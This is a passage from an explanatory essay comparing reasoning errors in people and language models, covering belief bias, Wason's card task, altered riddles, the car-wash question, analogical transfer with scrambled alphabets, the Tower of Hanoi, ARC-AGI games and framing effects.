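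- Syllogisms: judge whether an argument is valid.
- Wason's cards: choose exactly two cards to check a rule, which was either realistic (travellers leaving the country must show a passport) or arbitrary (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion).

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested five main models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions (Flan-PaLM 2), and GPT-3.5. They first posted their preprint in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* and later revised it to include people. In 2023, 625 people in the United Kingdom each answered one problem of each kind. The researchers then recruited another 360 people and offered them 50 pence for solving the card problem correctly.

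People and models both did well on the simple inferences. Belief had no detectable effect on their accuracy there, but it had a large effect on the syllogisms. The table gives the accuracy of three models, calculated from the preprint's statistical results. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
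| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

People were also clearly more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Like most of the models, they erred mainly by accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. They paid more attention to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. Even among problems of the same type, the syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for models too. Judged by which inputs cause mistakes, this is one of the better examples of an error that people and models share.

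People and models matched less closely on the card problem. Choosing two cards at random gives the right pair one time in six, or 17%, and people as a whole did no better. The preprint's figures imply that the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, got about 38% right with realistic rules and 16% with arbitrary ones. The others got about 12% and 8%, respectively. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on arbitrary rules, so low scores are not limited to online volunteers. The models generally did better than people and benefited more from realistic rules.

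The models also made different mistakes from people. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned, or two cards that concerned the same half of the rule. Models made these mistakes less often, but they more often chose a card the rule did not apply to, like the F in Wason's version. This difference depends partly on how the researchers scored the models. They adjusted each answer's probability for how likely the model was to produce it without the question. Without this adjustment, some models' mistakes looked more like people's, and the larger PaLM 2 scored over 75% with every kind of rule.

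Lampinen and colleagues also compared models' confidence with how long people took to answer the same problems. They measured confidence by how much more probable a model's chosen answer was than the next most probable one. Models were less confident on problems that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the model was right. This relationship was weaker for syllogisms than for simple inferences, and it did not hold for the card problems. Response time is an indirect measure of doubt, since people also take longer to read a long sentence. Still, the relationship is unusual evidence that the same problems cause something like hesitation in both people and models.

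People who took longer on the card puzzles did better, mainly when the rules were realistic. A strong model improved on the arbitrary and nonsense rules when the researchers had it write out its reasoning, but people remained near chance on those rules. The human result is only a correlation, and people who are good at such puzzles may choose to spend longer on them.

The experiment does not show why models have belief bias. They may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or they may have learned to rely on believability because believable conclusions are true more often than unbelievable ones, as any system that learns from ordinary experience, or from text about it, might. Lampinen and colleagues suggest training models on altered data to find out which explanation is right. The first would mean that models inherited the bias from people, and the second that people and models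 learned the same shortcut separately.

### Belief bias in reasoning models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms in 2025. Twelve did better when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The best models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gaps of less than two points. The largest gap was 46.9 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking also had a large gap, despite its training in step-by-step reasoning.

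These gaps are hard to interpret because half of the syllogisms used invented words, such as "blargs" and "zimons". Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable, although people have no prior beliefs about invented things. A model that calls arguments invalid too often would fail the valid nonsense problems and appear to have a belief bias. The near-zero gaps are therefore more informative than the large ones, because a model with no gap probably isn't relying much on belief.

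Reasoning models still do better on Wason's card task when the rule is social. Abe and colleagues wrote 80 problems with rules about what someone must or must not do, such as a nurse wearing gloves when there is blood, and 80 with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got all of the social problems right and 70% of the arbitrary ones. Qwen3-32B got 98.8% and 60%. Both models did far better on the arbitrary rules than people do.

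The mistakes behind the 70% differ from the usual human ones. On the arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b chose each of the two necessary cards at least 95% of the time, including the one that most people miss. Its mistake was usually to add an unnecessary card. Abe and colleagues conclude that matching bias describes model errors better than confirmation bias does, but they note that reasoning models on arbitrary rules are an exception, because the unnecessary cards they chose were more often ones that the rule did not name.

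Written reasoning doesn't always remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility. They still produced logical-looking steps towards whichever verdict matched the conclusion's plausibility, which resembles the stocking shoppers' made-up explanations. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models change their conclusions when they receive conflicting evidence. Most favoured what they already believed, but extended reasoning suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B.

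There is less evidence about what happens inside the models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes that researchers had shown content effects in many kinds of logical problem without explaining the mechanism. It is therefore easier to show that people and models behave alike than to show that they do so for the same reason.

### Riddles with a detail changed

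In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. The surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and people miss it if they assume surgeons are men.

Familiarity with a riddle can lead models to give its usual answer even after the wording has changed. In examples that the engineer Riley Goodside collected in 2024, models answered "the mother" to altered versions of the surgeon riddle in which that could not be right, sometimes even when the prompt stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this with the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Early and smaller models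 often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that in both cases the question resembles a familiar one so closely that it triggers the familiar answer before the details are checked.

The Moses question is a better parallel than the surgeon riddle because people and models fail on the same wording. People tend to fail on the original surgeon riddle, while models tend to fail on the altered one. A similar reversal is possible when the question is whether a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of feathers. People who answer "bricks" are misled by what they know about bricks. Someone who has memorized the riddle would avoid that mistake, but might answer "they weigh the same" when asked about two pounds of bricks and one pound of feathers. Both are errors of association, though the first comes from knowledge of the world and the second from knowledge of the riddle.

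A species-fair version of the surgeon test would therefore use people who had heard the original riddle many times. Grzankowski and colleagues think people may be less vulnerable than models to the altered version. They give examples of such slips but no error rates for people or models, on either this riddle or the Moses question.

### Walking to the car wash

For one question from 2026, there are results for both people and language models. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, though walking would normally make sense for such a short distance.

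In February 2026, Felix Wunderlich tested 53 models on the question for the software company Opper, and a polling firm asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of the people chose "drive". Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose it in all ten attempts, 33 never chose it, and 15 chose it in some attempts but not others.

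Some participants presumably answered at random. But half of them would have chosen "drive", so random answers alone could explain the errors only if 57% of participants had answered randomly. That seems high, so many people probably did miss the point.

Wunderlich describes GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten, as about as reliable as the average human. But the human figure counts one answer per person, so it doesn't measure how consistent each person is. GPT-5 gave both answers to the same question, whereas most people may always give the same one. A right answer also doesn't prove that a model noticed the problem. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

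*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that detects answers like this, using 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ in one detail. In one version a hidden requirement applies, as in the car wash question. In the other it doesn't, for example because the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can walk. A model that always says "drive" gets the first version right and the second wrong. The table shows how often people and some of the models, tested in July 2026, chose the option that would be right if the hidden requirement applied.

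| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro separated the two versions better than the human raters did. All ten models applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. On these questions they were more often too cautious, so the popular picture of models that overlook the obvious is only partly right. They still missed many requirements of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

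The human figures overstate how well people do on these questions. Li and colleagues used trained, paid raters and kept only questions on which at least four of five agreed, which removed those that people found confusing. The 10,000 people who answered the car-wash question had no such training.

Li and colleagues also tested how distance and the need for the car affect the answers of seven open models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, required an immediate answer, and measured the probability of "walk" and "drive". Anyone who understood the problem would choose "drive" at every distance, but the models' preference for walking fell gradually as the distance grew, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models favoured "walk" at 100 metres and switched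 to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, got the question right only because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

This looks like two associations added together. The same test would be easy to run on people. Those who chose "walk" at 50 metres would presumably not choose it at five kilometres, and if errors became gradually less common as the distance increased, that would be good evidence of a shared cause.

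### Association and reasoning

Critics often treat slips like these as proof that models don't reason. They argue that a model that could reason would succeed wherever reasoning is enough, so if a model fails these puzzles, its successes elsewhere probably have another explanation, such as memorised answers.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that nobody draws this conclusion about people. When people commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone, psychologists infer that they sometimes use shortcuts, not that they can't reason about probability. Similarly, someone who answers "two" to the Moses question has relied on association but may reason carefully about the next question. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that such slips may reveal associative processing in both people and models but don't show that either lacks other kinds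 of reasoning.

This seems right as a reply to the critics, but it doesn't show that models can reason, because a system that only made associations would make the same slips. There is plenty of independent evidence that people can reason, and a defender of models needs similar evidence that models can. The best candidates are problems on which association gives the wrong answer or none at all. The scores of 60% and 70% on arbitrary card rules are some evidence, because those rules connect things that have no ordinary connection. The results on syllogisms where Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no belief bias are also some evidence.

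A model that slips may still have the relevant knowledge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused to go along with 54.8% of them. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that had fooled a model and rewrote those that had not. No people took the test. When the researchers dropped the misleading request and asked about the underlying fact, models that had noticed a problem but complied anyway could often supply the relevant common sense. GLM-5.1 noticed the flaw and complied in 44% of all cases, more often than it refused. People who know that Noah built the ark but answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses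 took aboard are in a similar position, though they don't usually notice the flaw first.

Wu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt removed much of the problem, and they take this as further evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge. But every request in their test contains a trap, so a prompt that led a model to treat every request as a trap would also raise its score. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and scored both versions of each question. Only one of the 12 combinations brought a reliable improvement, and it was small. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference, though some of them already reason before answering by default.

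The parallel with human slips has limits. In 2024, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave seven models classic problems from the psychology of reasoning. The models often went wrong, but many of their wrong answers were not the ones people typically give, and the same model could answer the same question differently on different attempts. Those models are now old, but gpt-oss-120b's mistakes with the cards also differ from people's. Such differences are stronger evidence against a shared cause than against the models' ability to reason. A model that correctly picks the 7, which most people miss, but also wrongly picks the F has made an unusual mistake while getting the hard part right.

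## Familiar problems in a new form: scrambled alphabets and longer puzzles

A model that answers "the mother" to an altered surgeon riddle applies an old answer where it doesn't belong. Students often make the opposite mistake. They learn a method but don't think of using it on a problem that looks different, even though it would work. Psychologists call the successful use of a method on a new problem "transfer." People transfer less readily than critics imply when they say, as they often do, that people transfer what they learn and language models don't.

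### A fortress and a tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

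Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it is mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. He therefore sends a small group down each road, and they all reach the fortress at the same time. When the researchers told students to use the story, 76% came up with at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story.

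The instruction mattered a great deal. In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then received the doctor's problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved it, but far fewer did without the hint. *The use of diagrams in analogical problem solving* (Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak, 2001) gives the usual figures as about 10% of people finding the solution with no story, about 30% after reading the story, and about 80% once someone tells them it may help.

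Many of the students therefore remembered the solution and could adapt it, but did not notice that it applied. Hashemi and Tubau (2025), in *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, repeated the experiment online and found even less transfer. Of 64 undergraduates who read the standard story, 92% summarised it correctly, but only 5% solved the doctor's problem unprompted, and the hint raised the total to only 36%. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, some students worked out the general's plan themselves. Only 41% of them went on to solve the doctor's problem, even though they knew that the first problem might help.

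How people learn the first problem affects whether they apply it to the second. Pedone and colleagues showed students arrows converging on a point. Still diagrams helped hardly anyone before the hint, but 55% of students who saw the arrows move solved the problem without it. Hashemi and Tubau found that people made the connection more often if they had invented a parallel story of their own. Both methods may lead people to remember the idea of forces that meet, rather than details about soldiers and roads.

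Giving the same test to a current model would show little, because the doctor's problem and its solution appear in many psychology textbooks. Researchers have mostly used artificial puzzles instead.

### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, introduced puzzles of this kind:

> If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?

Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place. The same puzzle also works in a scrambled alphabet. Researchers have used one that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, followed by the other twelve letters.

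Suppose x y l k changes to x y l w. In this alphabet w comes right after k, so the rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after r is q, so t n j r becomes t n j q. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would say t n j s. In a harder version, the last letter moves forward two places in the alphabet, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a.

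These puzzles test whether a solver can find a rule and apply it to unfamiliar material. They put the example and the new problem side by side, so the solver doesn't have to notice that the two are connected, which is where people fail with the fortress story.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to 57 students and to GPT-3, an OpenAI model. GPT-3 did better than the average student. The types of puzzle that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.70. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to reason by analogy without direct training.

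Hodel and West suspected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 was partly reciting its training data. They introduced the scrambled alphabet above, and GPT-3 did worse with it. Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave 263 people 14 puzzles each and tested three OpenAI models on the same kinds of puzzles. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols.

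The human advantage shrank when the puzzles became harder. When solvers also had to apply the rule to, for example, doubled letters or a reversed string, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%. People's robustness therefore did not extend to every puzzle of this type.

Children show the same robustness. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

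| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models scored higher than the children on the ordinary alphabet, but all four scored lower on the symbols. By the test of inputs, this was a real difference between people and the models of that time.

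### Whether the scrambled alphabet tests counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and his co-authors defend their original conclusion by arguing that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. This requires counting, which language models were notoriously bad at. If this explanation is right, counting is an auxiliary factor, and the low scores are weak evidence about how well the models reason by analogy.

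To test this, they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code mainly to look up the positions of letters, and it solved the puzzles about as well as nearly 200 human participants. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. About 46% of the errors by the version with code followed some other valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

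The experiment shows that GPT-4 could find the rule, since the code supplied only positions. Counting may not have been the original obstacle, though, because the version with code also usually wrote out its reasoning at length, while the researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer. Either the code or the written reasoning could explain the improvement.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty with counting is not the whole explanation. A rule that moves a letter one place requires only finding the next letter, and Lewis and Mitchell had confirmed that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an invented alphabet. In a similar check by Stevenson and colleagues, Claude 3.5 named neighbouring letters and symbols about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its answers to the puzzles got worse from one alphabet to the next. The model could do the single step but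 often failed when it also had to find a rule and apply it. Stevenson and colleagues had limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps.

Millière and Rathkopf favor the counting explanation, but they point out that people must also keep track of how many steps to take. They suggest that this hampers people less than models because people can look back at the printed alphabet. A model also has the alphabet in its input, so the difference would have to come from how easily each can use the list, which nobody has measured directly.

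Lewis and Mitchell's other puzzles are harder to explain by counting. Each is a three-by-three grid of digits that follows a pattern, and the solver fills in the missing cell. When the missing cell was in the usual bottom right-hand corner, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When it could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4 got 48% and people got 77%. GPT-4 had not misread the grid, because it could locate the missing cell in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its score. A general inability to handle unfamiliar material would not explain why GPT-4 was brittle to one change and robust to the other.

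Part of this dispute no longer applies to recent models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran five current models on the scrambled-alphabet puzzles from the 2024 reply. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the puzzles whose rule involved neighbouring letters and 97.3% of those whose rule involved steps of two. People in the earlier experiment scored 51.5% on the second kind. Long and colleagues describe no code tool in their set-up, so written reasoning seems to have been enough.

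Other models did much worse. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 58.7% with neighbouring letters and 29.5% with steps of two. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right on two-step puzzles that required replacing a wrong letter in a sequence. All the puzzles use the same scrambled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so it may have been in some models' training data. That could have helped GPT-5.4, but it would not explain why other models from the same year did badly. The failure that Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 now occurs in some models and settings but not others.

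### Ten discs and 1,023 moves

Unlike letter puzzles, which stay short but change the material, the Tower of Hanoi makes the problem longer and keeps the material the same. It has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

There is a simple method. To move ten discs, first move the top nine to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the nine back on top of it. Moving nine discs works the same way with eight, and so on down. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

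M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with seven discs and 1,023 with ten. A player who knows the method can still slip. If slips are independent and each move is right with probability p, the chance of a flawless run is p raised to the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
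| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |

Very small differences in accuracy thus separate usually succeeding from almost always failing. One would expect the scores of a player who understands the puzzle but is slightly careless to drop steeply as discs are added.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports such a drop. Its researchers gave reasoning models from early 2025 the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which the paper treats as a limit on their reasoning. It also reports that putting the method in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the models were failing to carry out the steps rather than to discover them.

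Many readers objected that the models had run out of space, because the number of moves doubles with each disc and a model's output length is limited. The Apple researchers answer that the collapse came well within that limit, and that the first wrong move came early. With eight discs it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten, usually within the first 100 moves.

This answers the objection about space well, but it doesn't rule out carelessness. If the first slip typically comes around move 40, the model slips on roughly one move in 40. At that rate, its chance of completing 255 moves without a slip is below 0.2%, so ordinary slips would produce early first errors. Carelessness alone would not make a solver stop early, however, so it fits less well with another of Apple's findings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that beyond a certain number of discs, the models failed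 and tended to write shorter, incomplete answers.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also tests the objection about space directly, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time so that no single answer has to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight discs. Output limits do not explain the failures with moderate towers, though they were part of the problem with very tall ones.

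*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues instead that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so a long solution is tedious rather than hard. Several of the models wrote short programs to print the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs, and nearly all the programs were right. This shows that the models could state the general method. It is weaker evidence that they had reasoned it out, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and they may have remembered it.

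The comment also identified a plain mistake in another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' failures on these impossible versions as errors. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that models succeeded on solvable versions even with more than 100 pairs.

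### Whether people would do better

The Apple experiments had no human participants, and a common reply was that most people could not write out 1,023 correct moves either. Gary Marcus, discussing the paper in June 2025, granted that many people go wrong with eight discs. But he argued that people invented calculators and computers to get long, tedious problems right, and that a general artificial intelligence should combine human adaptability with that reliability. That is a reasonable standard for a useful machine, but it doesn't bear on whether the errors differ in kind, because a machine can be less reliable than a calculator in the same way that a person is.

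A fair comparison with humans would also have to account for what each can see. A person can usually see the discs and would notice at once if a large one sat on a small one, while a model has only its own text. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disc attempt by Qwen3-4B, a very small model. The first 22 moves are correct, but move 23 puts disc 5 on a peg that already holds the smaller disc 3. The model then makes 40 more moves and states at move 63 that the puzzle is solved, although any solution takes at least 127. A person reciting the moves with closed eyes might make the first mistake, but it is harder to imagine them stopping halfway without sensing that something was wrong. However, this is one run by one weak model.

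People have trouble with the Tower of Hanoi when its appearance changes. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people puzzles with the same structure but different stories, and some versions took 16 times as long to solve as others. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found something similar in everyday reasoning. They gave short scenarios to 142 people and 46 models, and people chose the more likely completion only 71% of the time. Nearly everyone knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but many answered incorrectly when the soup was on the table, where it would get colder.

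People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when the same question came up again, so these were not just lapses of attention. Many of the models erred on the same scenarios as people. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) were more accurate than people, but their answers were less like people's. Failing to carry knowledge from one version of a problem to another therefore does not by itself distinguish machines from people.

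Checking every step, an old remedy for slips, also worked in the Tower of Hanoi. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on a small OpenAI model completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model produced one move from a description of the current position, and the system repeated the call until one answer had a clear lead over the others. Such voting removes random slips but not mistakes that a model makes every time. The result therefore supports the view that the model's errors on single moves were mostly slips, although the researchers supplied the method and the division into steps.

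### Games without instructions

Another problem with using the Tower of Hanoi to test reasoning is that it appears many times in models' training data. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC-AGI tests to need as little prior knowledge as possible. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the second version in 2025, the average human tester had solved about 60% of the tasks, and at least two people had solved each one.

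Programs have now passed that figure. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the foundation's annual contest, which were announced on 4 December 2026. The winner solved 91.25% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85%. All the winning programs can run offline, without access to a commercial model.

The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a program takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A program gets 100% if it finishes every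 level of every game without using more actions than this human baseline.

The best models scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 in March and 7.78% in July. The July score, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled the company because the model had recently proved a famous conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the harness. The model's score roughly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that it kept its earlier reasoning as it played and compressed old material when space ran short. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

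Forgetting one's own reasoning is an auxiliary factor. People who played the games remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a test that prevented this would be a poor measure of their ability to learn. Letting the model keep its reasoning makes the comparison more species-fair.

Other kinds of help are more debatable. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored 99%. The researchers reran low-scoring games on a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the scores. More importantly, the harness contains a strategy that people devised, so the score reflects both the model and that strategy, whereas the human players had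 to devise their own.

OpenAI's next model closed most of the gap without that strategy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that it scored 62.7% on the foundation's unpublished games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a set-up specific to the developer. According to Faisal, by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with such an adapter, and the best program in the offline contest had scored 72.56%.

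At their best, current models learn these games in about as few moves as people playing them for the first time. The score counts only actions, so a model can compute for a long time before each move without lowering its score. The standard-harness run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000. But people may also think as long as they like, and the number of actions is the right measure of how much experience a player needs.

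In February 2026, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman) listed inferring rules from a few examples among the weaknesses that come from the models' architecture and training. That was a fair summary of research up to 2025, but ten months later, these results make the weakness look much less fundamental.

### How many examples, and how far they carry

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that it was obvious that models generalise dramatically worse than people. One of his examples was teenagers, who learn to drive in hours. He allowed that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but argued that it cannot have prepared them for mathematics or programming, so people must also have a better way of learning.

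The claim has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that models need far more examples than people do to learn something, and the second is that what models learn carries over to fewer new situations.

Sutskever is plainly right about the number of examples in initial training. GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text, according to Webb and his co-authors. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who in 2023 organised a contest to train models on as little text as a child hears, estimate that a child hears under 100 million words by the age of 13. The difference is several thousandfold. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) calls this inefficiency one of the major limitations of current models.

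The ratio overstates the gap somewhat. Children also learn from what they see, touch and do, as Buckner suggests in his point about the hidden examples in human experience. GPT-3's training text covered law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so some of the extra text gave it a breadth of knowledge that no child has. Neither difference seems likely to explain a factor of thousands.

Once trained, GPT-5.4 can pick up the rule of a letter puzzle from one example, and GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game in about as many moves as a person. This learning happens in the model's input and doesn't change its weights, so it lasts only as long as the conversation or the notes, whereas a teenager who has learned to drive still knows how the next morning. Still, the two cases show that only one kind of learning, the training itself, needs enormous amounts of data, and that training on so much text can produce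 a system that then learns certain things quickly.

It is harder to say how far learning transfers. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* contrasts models with people, who can transfer a structure learned in one domain to another and so learn rapidly. People can do this, but they are poor at doing it spontaneously between remote subjects. Most of those who read the fortress story didn't transfer its structure, even minutes later.

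The older results on scrambled alphabets supported Sutskever's second claim, but the newer ones do not. They still leave part of the claim untested. In the same interview, he compared a model to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests and turns out to be less useful in a job than a friend who practised for 100. His complaint is that skills gained through heavy training in one area fail to transfer to others. Puzzles that fit in a single prompt do not test this, and neither do the ARC games, because developers may have trained their models on many similar ones. To test it, researchers would need to teach people and models the same new skill from the same number of examples, then give them a problem from a distant field without mentioning that the skill might help.

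## Small changes to a question or an image

A scrambled alphabet gives the solver something new to learn, but other experiments change only a small detail, such as a name, the order of the answers or a few pixels. Critics call a model brittle when such a change alters its answer. Pollsters and psychologists have known for decades that small changes in wording alter people's answers too, though the critics often assume that a person would have answered as before.

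Whether a changed answer is a mistake depends on what the change conveys.

- Meaning: setting traps for rats and setting traps for cats differ by one letter, and a careful reader should judge them differently. Here the mistake is to give the same answer.
- A hint about the speaker's intent: "Wouldn't you agree that the country is united?" asks the same thing as a neutral question, but it suggests which answer the speaker expects. Responding to a hint can be sensible, since speakers usually have a reason for what they say.
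- Nothing: a typo, or a dash in place of a colon, tells the reader nothing about the question. The answer should stay the same.

Only the last case is plainly brittleness, and many of the disputes below are about where a particular change belongs.

### Framing, answer order and the captain's age

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known human example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody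 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

The two wordings describe the same outcomes, so the reversal looks irrational. But in 2014 David Mandel argued that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the first programme better than one that saves exactly 200. The effect vanished in his experiments when he made the numbers exact. Christina Chick and colleagues still found the effect in 2016 after removing the ambiguity, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3 in 2023, but the disease problem is so well known that a model could reproduce the usual human answers from memory.

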